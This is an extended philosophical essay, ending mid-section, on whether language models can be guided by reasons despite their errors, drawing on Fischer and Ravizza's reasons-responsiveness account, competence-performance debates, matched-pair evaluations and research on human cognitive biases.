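# Whether language models can be guided by reasons despite their errors

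## What it means to respond to reasons, and how a language model works

An agent is reasons-responsive when it can recognise considerations for or against an action or belief, and can act or believe because of them. The term comes from the philosophy of action, where the agents are nearly always human and most writers assume that ordinary adults have this capacity. Whether language models also have it is disputed. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are artificial neural networks that developers train first to predict text and then to converse, reason or carry out tasks. They produce fluent text on almost any subject and solve difficult problems in mathematics and programming, but they also make up facts, contradict themselves and fail at inferences that look simple. Some philosophers and researchers conclude from these failures that reasons never guide a language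 model, and that its output only resembles that of someone guided by reasons. Others reply that human beings also err systematically and still count as agents.

The dispute is partly philosophical, about what must be true of anything, human or not, for reasons to guide it. It is also about what a language model is and how training shapes it.

### Reasons, and being guided by them

Most philosophers distinguish two senses of the word "reason". A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or belief, whether or not anyone notices it. A motivating reason is a consideration on which an agent actually bases an action or belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes normative reasons as, roughly, those that a well-informed and impartial observer would judge to favour the action, and motivating reasons as those that the agent herself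 takes to favour it.

Suppose a dinner guest is allergic to walnuts. The allergy is a normative reason for the host to leave them out of the cake, even if the host doesn't know about it. Anna, the host, does know and leaves the walnuts out because of the allergy, so her motivating reason is also a normative one. Clara, hosting another dinner, leaves walnuts out because she has confused two friends and believes that a guest who happily eats them is allergic. The supposed allergy is her motivating reason, but she has no corresponding normative reason. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more extreme case, a man named Galahad whose false beliefs and mad desires explain his actions without justifying them.

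Ben's guest has the same allergy, but Ben doesn't know about it and leaves the walnuts out because the shop had none. He does what the allergy favours, so he conforms to the reason, but it doesn't guide him. Anna and Ben differ in what they would have done in other circumstances, which nobody could tell by inspecting the cake. If the shop had stocked walnuts, Ben would have used them and Anna would not. If her guest had not had the allergy, Anna might have used them too.

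Like the cake, a correct answer from a language model conforms to the reasons there are, but one correct answer doesn't show whether those reasons played any part in producing it. To find out, we have to look at a range of cases and say which range matters.

### Fischer and Ravizza's account

The most influential answer comes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who asked what control a person must have over an action to deserve praise or blame for it. *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, starts from the idea that a person has this control when the action comes from her own mechanism and that mechanism is responsive to reasons. "Mechanism" just means the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation or an overpowering urge. The test for responsiveness keeps that process fixed and varies the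 reasons. Someone acting from a compulsion today therefore fails the test, even if she would listen to reason tomorrow in a calmer state.

Responsiveness consists of receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to turn recognised reasons into choice and action. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, a critical study of Fischer and Ravizza's account, retraces how they reject two simpler views of how much of each is needed for control before arriving at their own.

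Strong responsiveness requires that, whenever the mechanism operates and there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent recognises that reason, chooses accordingly and carries out the choice. A weak-willed shoplifter who knows that stealing is wrong and could resist his desire, but steals anyway, fails this test. He is plainly responsible for the theft, but this standard implies that he is not.

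Weak responsiveness requires only one possible scenario in which the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and acts on it. Imagine a shoplifter who would refrain from stealing only if a teenager at the café next door were reading the novel *Ham on Rye*, because he would see this as a reason not to steal. He meets the requirement, but hardly anyone would say that this quirk gives him control over his stealing. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns.

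Their solution, moderate responsiveness, requires receptivity to be regular but allows reactivity to be weak. The agent needs to react to a sufficient reason in only one scenario.

The asymmetry exists because recognising a reason once could be an accident. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, illustrate this with Eric, who regards a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a ticket to the Super Bowl. If he wouldn't also regard a price of $1,001 or $5,000 as a reason, he hasn't grasped what was wrong with $1,000. A receptive agent understands how reasons fit together, and that if one is sufficient, a stronger one must be too. Fischer and Ravizza imagine an interviewer who asks the agent about actual and hypothetical cases. The agent is regularly receptive if the answers form a pattern that the interviewer can understand, given the agent's own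 values and beliefs, and that is at least minimally grounded in reality.

They think reactivity requires no pattern because it is "all of a piece". On their view, if an agent acting on a given mechanism reacts to one sufficient reason, that shows the mechanism has the power to react to any. This is the most contested step in the account. Coates and Swenson report that the philosopher Michael McKenna would require reactions in more than one scenario. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) argues from psychopathy that both capacities divide into separate sub-systems, in which case a reaction to one sort of reason proves little about reactions to another. Since reactivity may not be all of a piece in people, it would be rash to assume that it is in a machine.

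Good answers in an interview also leave open whether the agent would have thought of the relevant consideration unaided, because the interviewer supplies the scenarios. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* reviews experiments on how autistic people reason about situations that differ from the actual one. Participants did as well as comparison groups when the experimenter spelled out the alternative situation, but had more trouble when they had to generate it themselves. In one study, among participants who had answered such a spelled-out question correctly, only 44% of the autistic group went on to pass a standard test of reasoning about another person's false belief, against 76% of the comparison group. The paper uses these results to argue that someone could meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions without being responsible for a range of actions. The narrower point about interviews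 applies to language models too, because much of the evidence about them comes from asking them questions.

The account leaves room for error from the outset. The weak-willed shoplifter acts against a reason he recognises but is still a reasons-responsive agent. Even receptivity requires a comprehensible pattern, not a perfect record. But some errors count heavily. Eric's indifference to $1,001 is a sign that he never had a sound grasp of prices.

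### Degrees of responsiveness

Fischer and Ravizza describe a threshold. Coates and Swenson add that agents above it can differ a good deal, and propose a way to measure the difference in each component.

Coates and Swenson illustrate reactivity with two friends who each promise to collect you from the airport and fail to turn up. Marcia was depressed and could not get off the couch. Thomas wanted to watch a film. Both saw that they ought to come, and both would have left the house if offered a million dollars or if there had been a fire, so both are at least weakly reactive. But Marcia would have needed a reason on that scale, whereas Thomas would have come if the film had been slightly duller. Coates and Swenson describe this difference using possible worlds, the complete ways things might have gone. An agent is more reactive the more closely the actual world resembles the nearest world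 in which the agent reacts to a sufficient reason. They admit that they have no mechanical procedure for measuring resemblance and that one has to judge it as a whole.

Receptivity varies in two ways. Some agents recognize a wider range of reasons than others, as a wine expert notices considerations that most drinkers miss. The pattern of reasons an agent recognizes may also be more or less intelligible. A man with little money who balks at $1,000 tickets but not at $500 ones is less erratic than Eric, though still a little puzzling. Coates and Swenson use both points to explain why a 14-year-old who robs a shop is less to blame than a 37-year-old who does the same.

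If responsiveness to reasons comes in degrees, a language model could fall somewhere between a thoughtful adult and something that doesn't respond to reasons at all. Its responsiveness could also be unusually uneven, broad in one subject and patchy in another.

This account began as a theory of moral responsibility, and not all of it applies to agency in general. Fischer and Ravizza require that the agent recognise some specifically moral reasons, which an agent in the wider sense need not do. Responsiveness to reasons also doesn't guarantee that blame is fitting. In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada argues that a system which learns by pursuing reward may deliberate, plan and control itself, and still not be truly responsible for what it does, because its designer or its biology fixed what it finds rewarding and learning from reward can't change that.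 He notes that the argument would cover human beings if their minds work the same way. Whether or not he is right about responsibility, he accepts that such a system may deliberate, so whether a machine can deliberate is a separate question from whether it is responsible.

### How a language model works

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of them, the network computes a probability for each token that might come next:

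P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", for example, a language model might give the highest probability to "be". *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how the network learns to do this. Training gradually adjusts its weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to reduce its prediction errors on a body of text that often contains trillions of words. Each token starts as a generic list of numbers. Layer by layer, the network updates that list with information from other relevant tokens, which is how it can link "it" to the right noun earlier in a sentence. To produce text, the system selects a probable next token, appends it, feeds the longer sequence back in and repeats. The selection usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers.

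This pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but doesn't reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of prompts with suitable responses. They then use responses that people have ranked to adjust the model to favour the kind of answer that people judged helpful, honest and harmless. This second step often uses reinforcement learning, in which a system produces outputs, receives a score for them, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well.

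The most advanced models go through another stage of training, in which they learn to write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before the answer. A single pass through the network allows only a limited number of sequential steps of computation, and some problems need more. When the model writes down a partial result, that result becomes part of the input for the next pass. Models with this training do consistently better on reasoning tasks, though this doesn't show that the written steps are the ones that produced the answer.

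Developers also build agents out of language models. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* divides such an agent into memory, a set of actions it can take on its memory or the outside world, and a procedure for choosing among them. In practice, a program calls the model in a loop. On each turn, the program builds a prompt from the agent's goals, memories and latest observations, gets a reply about what to do next, carries out the reply and records the result. A set of course slides, *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, describes a well-known early example, a simulated town with 25 characters that Park and colleagues built in 2023. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited others, collected suggestions and coordinated the event without a script for any of these steps.

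More recent agents write software, drive vehicles and use search engines and other tools. People still set most of these agents' final goals (Chai and Railton, 2026, *Agency in Humans and AI*). For example, a passenger names the destination and the vehicle works out the route. An agent's error may come from the model, the memory or the program around them, and it isn't always obvious which.

### Why "it only predicts tokens" does not settle the question

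Millière and Buckner reject the argument that a language model cannot reason or respond to reasons because all it does is predict the next token. They call this argument the redescription fallacy and find two mistakes in it. It overlooks later training, which optimises the model for things other than predicting text. It also confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Natural selection favours only reproduction, for example, but people do many other things.

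An experiment with the board game Othello makes the second mistake easier to see. Researchers trained a small network to predict the next move using only written records of moves, without showing it the board or giving it the rules. They found that they could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a square as flipped, the network's next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board. The network had learned to predict moves by keeping track of the board.

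Further study suggested, however, that the network relied on many local and sometimes conflicting rules of thumb rather than a single consistent method for representing the board. There is also no evidence that it played out future moves in search of a win. A system's design matters too, since mathematicians can prove that a given type of network can't perform some computations without extra steps. Within those limits, finding out what a system can do requires studying it after training, because neither its training objective nor the fluency of its output is enough to tell.

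### Agency on easier terms

Fischer and Ravizza write about ordinary human agents. Whether a machine is an agent at all is a more basic question, and the answer depends on how strictly one defines "agent". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, some beings seem to be genuine agents without being capable of intentional action.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin defends a modest condition of this kind in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*. He asks why a program that learns to play a game looks like an agent when a spam filter, which also learns, does not. He answers that the game-player is sensitive to the instrumental value of its outputs. Its moves affect the situations it faces later, and it learns to make moves that lead to good results over a whole episode, as when a chess player gives up a piece for a better position. A spam filter learns to label each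 message correctly, and the effects of those labels play no part in its training.

According to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, which summarises a later paper by Butlin, basic chatbots without further training are a borderline case. Chatbots that have undergone reinforcement learning qualify, with the reservation that they are trained on scores for single replies, not whole conversations. The characters in the simulated town also qualify, and agents that evaluate their past attempts and adjust are the clearest case.

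Leonard Dung, another philosopher, prefers a profile to a single condition. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, rates a system along five dimensions:

- goal-directedness, seeking certain states across many situations and in the face of disturbance;
- autonomy, starting to act without someone else's prompting and relying on what it has learned;
- efficacy, affecting the world without an intermediary;
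- planning, making decisions that depend on one another over time;
- intentionality, acting for reasons.

A plain chatbot does poorly on autonomy and efficacy because it waits for a prompt and produces only text. Dung's verdict applies to models without additions such as tools. Tools that let a system act directly on its surroundings would raise at least its efficacy.

Butlin and Dung disagree about what acting for reasons involves. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that a system which uses a model of its environment to search ahead may reasonably be said to act for reasons, because it represents facts that favour an action, given its goals, and selects the action on that basis. Dung replies that this shows only sophisticated goal-directedness. The human brain also calculates outcomes when it controls an arm movement, and nobody would call those calculations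 the person's reasons. He proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them, but he leaves open whether less would be enough.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply a much stricter standard for agency itself. In *Transforming Agency*, they deny that language models are autonomous agents, because a model is not the product of its own activity, doesn't generate its own goals and is not the sustained source of its interactions with the world. These objections concern the model's independence and would stand even if it never made a mistake, so studying its errors can neither support nor refute them.

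### What errors might damage

Errors are relevant to whether someone is guided by reasons, and such guidance has several parts. For her guest's allergy to guide Anna, she has to know that he has it and what he is allergic to. Her judgements have to stay consistent, so that she doesn't regard walnuts as dangerous to him on Friday and harmless on Saturday. She has to infer what follows, for instance that the walnut oil in the cupboard is unsafe for him too. She has to act on her conclusion when she bakes. And if someone asks why the cake is so plain, she should be able to give the true explanation.

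An error in one part of responding to reasons need not cause errors in the others. Clara was wrong about who had the allergy, but she drew the right conclusion from that belief, acted on it and could have explained why. Mistakes of fact, consistency and inference mainly concern receptivity, while a failure to act on one's own judgement concerns reactivity, on which Fischer and Ravizza are most lenient. Their conditions do not include self-explanation, except that their imaginary interviewer has to rely on the agent's answers.

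## When errors show that a capacity is missing

Critics who deny that reasons guide language models usually start from the models' mistakes. Their argument, the argument from failure, has a simple form:

1. A system that has a capacity performs well on all the tasks for which that capacity is enough.
2. Language models fail at some of those tasks.
3. So language models lack the capacity, and something else explains their successes.

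The capacity at issue here is responsiveness to reasons, though critics argue in the same way about understanding, planning and reasoning.

Read strictly, the first premise is false, since people who can add sometimes get sums wrong. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) set out a more careful version, in which failures only lower our confidence that the system has the capacity. They imagine a tutor whose student does well in arithmetic tests. The tutor then learns that the student scores no better than chance on tests set by other teachers, and wonders whether the student cheated or memorised the answers to questions that the tutor reuses. This is good reasoning, because the failures change the best explanation of the student's successes.

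### The fallacy and the eight-year-old

In *Going Whole Hog*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) argue that systems like ChatGPT are complete cognitive agents, with beliefs, goals and plans. They accuse many critics of the Performance–Existence Fallacy, the mistake of treating poor performance as evidence that a system has no linguistic or cognitive capacities. Children give irrelevant answers, make things up and burst into tears because an imaginary friend told them to, but nobody doubts that they have thoughts and plans. Cappelen and Dever also imagine aliens with perfect recall who decide that humans have no minds because we can't remember what happened 742 days ago.

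These examples show that a creature can perform badly and still have a mind. They leave open whether poor performance is sometimes evidence against having one, and Cappelen and Dever don't really deny that it is. They say a runner can be of Olympic standard even if he sometimes takes five or six minutes to run a mile, but not if he has never run one in under ten. They accept that cognitive tasks plausibly have a similar threshold. So it is a fallacy to conclude from a few failures that a capacity is missing, but the tutor does not commit it.

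Cappelen and Dever describe what they call the simple argument from failure. Someone who has watched ChatGPT apparently answer questions and make plans reads about a wider range of cases in which it fails, and concludes that the first impression was an illusion. Their parity reply is that humans fail in these ways too. Adults hold false and contradictory beliefs and have well-documented biases, yet they are our paradigm of rational agents. Any threshold for rational agency must therefore be one that ordinary people meet, including an eight-year-old who contradicts himself, gets facts wrong and invents things.

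The eight-year-old is a good counterexample to the strict first premise, but he shows only that errors like these are compatible with having a mind. Nobody decides whether a child has beliefs by counting his right answers. We see him look for a lost toy and avoid a hot stove, and we know that he is the same kind of creature as we are. With a language model, performance is most of the evidence, so failures weaken the case more. In a separate positive argument, Cappelen and Dever argue that we can simply observe ChatGPT answering questions, as we observe people doing so, and that anything that answers questions has beliefs and goals. But the example of the child gives a reader who doubts this observation no reason to accept it.

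The comparison with children also gives more support to the claim that a model has a mind at all than to the claim that it has any particular capacity. Many eight-year-olds can't do long division, and they grasp a narrower range of reasons than adults do. If a model did exactly as well as a child, that would support at most a child's degree of responsiveness to reasons.

### Too many errors

A critic may argue that models fail more often than even a young child would. Cappelen and Dever call this version of the argument Below the Bar. It has to be given up once models score well enough, and they point out that scores change quickly. For example, an early model solved 1% of a set of planning puzzles, and its successor soon did much better. Millière and Buckner report that leading models have since matched or exceeded human performance on tests of graduate-level science and advanced mathematics,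 though they still fail some trick questions.

A more lasting difficulty is deciding which tasks should set the standard. An eight-year-old will succeed at nearly every planning task if the tasks are like working out how to eat a candy bar, while even the best planner alive will fail if the task's description takes longer than a lifetime to read. Models will presumably do better than children on some sets of tasks and worse on others. Cappelen and Dever argue that it would be absurd to require a model to match the child on every task, because adults would fail that test too. If only some tasks count, the critic must explain which ones and why.

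This demand is fair, but a critic can meet it when the capacity is responsiveness to reasons. The most relevant tasks, like Fischer and Ravizza's test, compare cases where a reason is present with cases where it is absent, while changing little else. If a model gives the same answer whether or not a decisive reason is present, that failure bears directly on its receptivity to reasons. Poor results on an arbitrary kind of puzzle may be irrelevant to it.

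A critic who takes errors to show that a capacity is missing has to say what the capacity includes. Grzankowski and colleagues call this the specificity problem and illustrate it with belief. People usually feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against something they believe. If that discomfort is part of what belief is, a machine without it has no beliefs, however well it revises its claims. On a very permissive definition, even a chess computer has beliefs. It isn't clear which departures from human performance count as failures until someone decides which human features are essential to a capacity and which merely accompany it in humans.

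### Errors that are too wild

Some mistakes seem worse than others in a way that counting errors doesn't measure. Cappelen and Dever imagine various answers to the question "What is the capital of Missouri?" The right answer is Jefferson City. "St. Louis" is an ordinary mistake, since St. Louis is a large, famous city in the state. "Moscow" is harder to understand, and "Only on Tuesdays" suggests that the speaker hasn't grasped the question at all. Models sometimes give answers so wild that we doubt whether they were ever answering our questions, and Cappelen and Dever call this objection Off the Rails.

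One reply is that people give wild answers too, because of drugs, stress, dementia or distraction. A third-grader asked about Missouri may say that he flew in a helicopter yesterday. The other reply is that a wild answer stops being alarming once an explanation makes sense of it. The man who said "Only on Tuesdays" thought the question was whether he still goes to yoga. Cappelen and Dever offer similar explanations for models. When ChatGPT gave the stock solution to an altered version of a familiar puzzle, it behaved like a student who reads too fast, and it gave the right answer when told to read carefully. They also suggest that a compulsion to answer whatever people ask may lead a model to reply with nonsense when a question has no true answer.

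Such explanations need to be tested, because otherwise a defender could excuse any answer, and no failure would count against a capacity. The explanation about yoga is easy to test by repeating the question clearly and seeing whether the man says "Jefferson City". Telling the model to read carefully is a similar but weaker test, because a critic who thinks that the model merely retrieves similar text can reply that the extra words made the prompt less similar to the familiar puzzle. The compulsion to answer is so far just a supposition. One could test it by explicitly allowing the model to reject the question and seeing whether it stops giving nonsense answers.

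Grzankowski and colleagues are sympathetic to the idea that models have beliefs, but they agree that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors would be strong evidence against it. It does have to be a pattern. A boy who once talks about helicopters when asked about Missouri was excited that day. If he replied like that to every question about geography, we would conclude that he didn't understand them. (Cappelen and Dever deal separately with the complaint that models fail at tasks that are too easy to fail.)

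### Competence and performance

Explaining away a failure in this way relies on the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, the behaviour that shows it imperfectly. A student can do well in an exam without competence by cheating, or panic and do badly despite knowing the subject. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, restate the distinction so that it doesn't presuppose a human mind. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They complain that researchers who study language models mostly apply the distinction in one direction, warning that high scores don't prove competence but forgetting that low scores don't disprove it.

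Millière and Rathkopf call one resulting mistake auxiliary oversight. It is the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence, when something incidental may have caused it, such as the task requiring an extra skill. One experiment they describe is by Hu and Frank, who asked models which was the better English sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Hu and Frank also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two sentences, without asking the question. The models often did better by this second measure, so some of them kept track of grammar without being able to report on it.

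Unequal conditions can also distort comparisons between models and people. One study found that people beat language models on sentences with several clauses nested inside one another, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen gave the models a few examples, the models did as well as the people or better.

Other obstacles lie inside the model. One experimental model refines its internal state in rounds before it answers. When it had to fill a gap in a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because something was too big, it favoured "jars" after a few rounds and the right answer, "glow sticks", after more. One mechanism can also interfere with another. Small networks that had developed a general method for clock arithmetic still got new sums wrong until further training removed their memorised answers.

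*Understanding LLM Failures*, a 2026 paper, concludes that "it failed to reason" is a hypothesis, because an error might originate in the way the system splits text into tokens, in the network's computation, in the selection of the next token, or in earlier output that the model takes back in as input. The hypothesis can be tested by changing one stage and seeing whether the error persists. For instance, models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues note that a model may receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters, and they compare the failure to a problem of perception.

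The phrase "under ideal conditions" can be read too broadly. It should allow help that removes an obstacle but not help that does the task for the model. If a travel assistant's prompt includes an instruction to check for strikes, it supplies the consideration that a receptive agent ought to notice, just as Fischer and Ravizza's interviewer does. Millière and Rathkopf propose that an obstacle is incidental if it comes from parts of the system that don't contribute when the system succeeds. That criterion is sensible, but applying it may require looking inside the model, and researchers disagree about cases. When models did badly at letter puzzles that used a scrambled alphabet, Lewis and Mitchell inferred that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy, while Webb and colleagues attributed the errors to the need to count.

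Hidden competence also wouldn't be enough to show that a model is guided by reasons. Suppose a host knows that her guest's allergy rules out walnuts, but this knowledge never affects what she bakes. She is receptive to the reason, but it doesn't guide her. Reactivity to reasons consists partly in acting on them, at least under suitable conditions, so performance is more than fallible evidence of that capacity.

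The other mistake that Millière and Rathkopf describe is mechanistic chauvinism, which is to dismiss a model's method because it isn't the human one. A model that adds by looking up each sum in a memorised table isn't competent at addition, because it fails on any sum that isn't in the table. But a model that has learned a general procedure for adding is competent, even if no human adds that way. Competence depends on how general and flexible the method is. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 text, connects this mistake with what the primatologist Frans de Waal called "anthropodenial", the refusal to see a capacity in an animal because it doesn't take a recognisably human form. Fischer and Ravizza's account doesn't require a human mechanism either.

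### Clever Hans and Clever Mathematician

Successes need the same scrutiny as failures, because a system can be right for the wrong reasons. Millière and Buckner give two common causes. The training data may have included the test questions or very similar ones, or the model may have learned a superficial statistical cue that happens to correlate with the right answers.

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes an experiment in which her group gave people and three advanced models puzzles made of coloured grids. Solvers had to work out a rule from examples and apply it to a new grid. When people produced the correct grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, while the models did so only about 70% of the time. In the remaining cases, the models stated a rule that was wrong or that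 fitted the examples through an unintended feature, such as the numbers the researchers had used to encode the colours. Scoring only the grids would count all of these answers as successes.

Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, is the classic case. He answered questions by tapping a hoof, and appeared to do arithmetic, read clocks and recognise composers. An official study in 1904 pronounced his abilities genuine, partly because he could perform when his trainer was away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. People unwittingly changed their expression when he reached the right number, and he had learned to stop tapping when they did. Some critics think language models resemble Hans, and that their apparent planning is approximate recall of plans in the training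 data.

Cappelen and Dever argue that a simpler explanation doesn't always rule out a richer one. Their example is Clever Mathematician, a character who proves theorems by watching an audience of mathematicians. He makes a few marks on the blackboard, sees their eyes light up as he begins to draw a tangent to a circle, and carries on. Their reactions become more informative with each step. He can prove lemmas, the smaller results on the way to a theorem, and use them to prove the theorem. Cappelen and Dever conclude that at some point he is simply a mathematician, and that recalling bits of old plans may likewise be a way of planning. They don't extend this to ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, which they compare to Hans because its trick works only in a narrow range and hardly adapts to what the user says.

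Grzankowski and colleagues set two conditions for a simpler explanation to displace a richer one. Accepting the simpler one must mean rejecting the richer one, and it must be the better explanation. Pfungst's explanation meets both. If Hans could add, he should have been able to do so when the questioner didn't know the answer, but he couldn't. "It only predicts the next token" does much less well. A model could predict the next token and also reason, and the explanation fits any output, so we can't use it to predict which tasks the model will fail. The hypothesis of approximate recall is a more serious rival because it predicts that performance will fall as problems become less like those in the training data.

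Cappelen and Dever make a related point about a safecracker who fails to open a safe. If he can open mechanical and digital locks but not biometric ones, we should credit him with that narrower ability, because it helps us predict which safes he can open. If his drill just slipped, saying only that "he can go through the motions of safecracking" explains very little, and we should instead say that he can open safes but sometimes fails.

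The Clever Mathematician example seems to me to give weaker support for guidance by reasons than its proponents think. If his audience mistakenly beams at an invalid step, he will take it, because he is moved by their approval. They respond to mathematical reasons, so he conforms to those reasons only as long as they do. He isn't responsive to the reasons himself, even if he and his audience can be said to do mathematics together.

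A language model has no audience to watch while it answers a new question, but developers train it on what people have written and on which answers people preferred. So the same doubt applies to its answers, which may follow the reasons or only what people tend to say and approve of. Telling which requires cases where the reasons support one answer and people tend to give or approve of another.

### The same score with and without responsiveness

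A count of errors can mislead. In a made-up example, a travel assistant should choose the bus if there is a rail strike and the train otherwise. Two systems each handle 100 journeys, 20 of them during a strike. System A takes account of strikes but makes random mistakes, and is right 80% of the time whether or not there is a strike. System B always picks the train. Both make 20 errors, but System B is wrong on every journey during a strike.

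| | Right during a strike (of 20) | Right with no strike (of 80) | Total right (of 100) | Both right on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 16 | 64 | 80 | 64% |
| System B | 0 | 80 | 80 | 0% |

The totals are identical. The last column comes from a different test, in which each journey appears in two versions that differ only in whether there is a strike. If A's lapses are independent, it gets both versions right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs. B never gets both right, because it gives the same answer to each.

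A system that ignores strikes can't do well on this test by luck either. If it picks the bus with a fixed probability p, whether or not there is a strike, and chooses independently each time, it gets both versions right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. A system that is right only 70% of the time in each condition makes more errors than B, but it is more responsive to strikes and gets both versions right in 49% of pairs. So in judging whether a system is guided by reasons, how its answers vary with the reasons matters more than how many of them are wrong.

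The example also shows why a single success is not enough. *Against Coercion* (2026) defends the view that weak responsiveness is sufficient for an agent, human or artificial, and that current models arguably show some responsiveness to reasons. But weak responsiveness requires only one suitable scenario, so an assistant that noticed one strike in a thousand could qualify, even though it would be too unreliable for planning a journey.

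Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested real models with matched pairs, though their pairs keep the right answer fixed and change the wording. The first version of each question described a line of people through statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. The second version reversed some statements ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffled their order. With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 was right 77.5% of the time on the original wording, but right on both versions in only 56.8% of pairs. When the newer GPT-5.4 could reason at length before answering, it was right more than 99% of the time on each version for lines of up to 1,024 people, but it did worse in a separate test with 2,048.

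Jiang and Zhai count a model as competent only if it answers every version correctly at every size. That is as strict as the strong responsiveness that Fischer and Ravizza reject for people, so a model that falls short may still have a fallible version of the capacity. Jiang and Zhai also warn against concluding that such a model has no useful reasoning ability. Their pairs test whether irrelevant changes in wording distract a model, and System B would be perfectly consistent under any rewording. The travel pairs instead test whether a model notices a relevant change, the strike.

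Matched pairs don't test whether the assistant would have looked for news of the strike unprompted, because they supply that news. A system can also pass them by tracking something that merely correlates with the reason. For example, a system C might pick the bus whenever the travel page has a red banner. If every strike notice in the test comes with a red banner, C gets every pair right. But C would also pick the bus if a red banner advertised the station café.

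Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise this problem for attempts to read a model's beliefs from its internal activity. Researchers train a small program, called a probe, to tell from that activity whether a statement is true. But most true statements in the training examples may also be widely believed, so the probe could be detecting whether a statement is widely believed rather than whether it is true. Millière and Buckner describe probes that did worse than chance on the negations of the statements they were trained on. Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers must also study behaviour in a wide variety of contexts.

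No finite set of contexts rules out every correlate. But people depend on correlates too. A traveller rarely sees a strike for herself, and a red banner may be her only evidence of one. Unlike system C, she stops relying on the banner when she learns that it is left over from last week, and she takes the train.

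## How human biases bear on human rationality

The parity reply depends on the claim that humans err systematically but are still guided by reasons. Hardly anyone disputes the errors, but some psychologists and philosophers think the errors show that people mostly don't act for reasons. If they are right, showing that language models are no worse than humans does little to show that reasons can guide the models.

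Much of the evidence concerns heuristics and cognitive biases. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for making judgements from only part of the available information. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from a standard of logic, probability or consistent choice.

### Linda

Linda is 31, single, very bright and outspoken. As a philosophy student, she cared a great deal about discrimination and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement?

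The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, put this question to 142 undergraduates, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For any two claims A and B:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

If five out of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers, at most five are feminist bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman propose that people judge each probability by how closely Linda resembles the typical member of the group. They call this the representativeness heuristic. It often works because typical cases tend to be common, but adding a detail can increase the resemblance while lowering the probability.

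Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. They asked another group to rate the probability of each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which gives no cue to contrast the two, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. When the plain statement said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, 57% made the error, as did 56% of those choosing which statement to bet on for a $10 prize. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, later found lower error rates when participants had a small incentive to answer correctly, and lower rates still when they could consult each other.

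A similar error was much easier to remove. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of these students, 65% gave the higher estimate for the narrower group. The share fell to 25% when the question was how many of 100 men fitted each description, and to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55.

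Tversky and Kahneman say it is obvious that people can understand and apply the conjunction rule. Untrained students often don't see that the rule determines the answer. They resemble a child who expects the amount of water to stay the same when it is poured into a taller glass, but is still swayed by the water's height. Doctors made the same kind of error about patients' symptoms in 91% of cases on average. When Tversky and Kahneman confronted another group of doctors with their mistakes, none defended their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

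### The same choice in different words

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group of 155 saw the same options described in terms of deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

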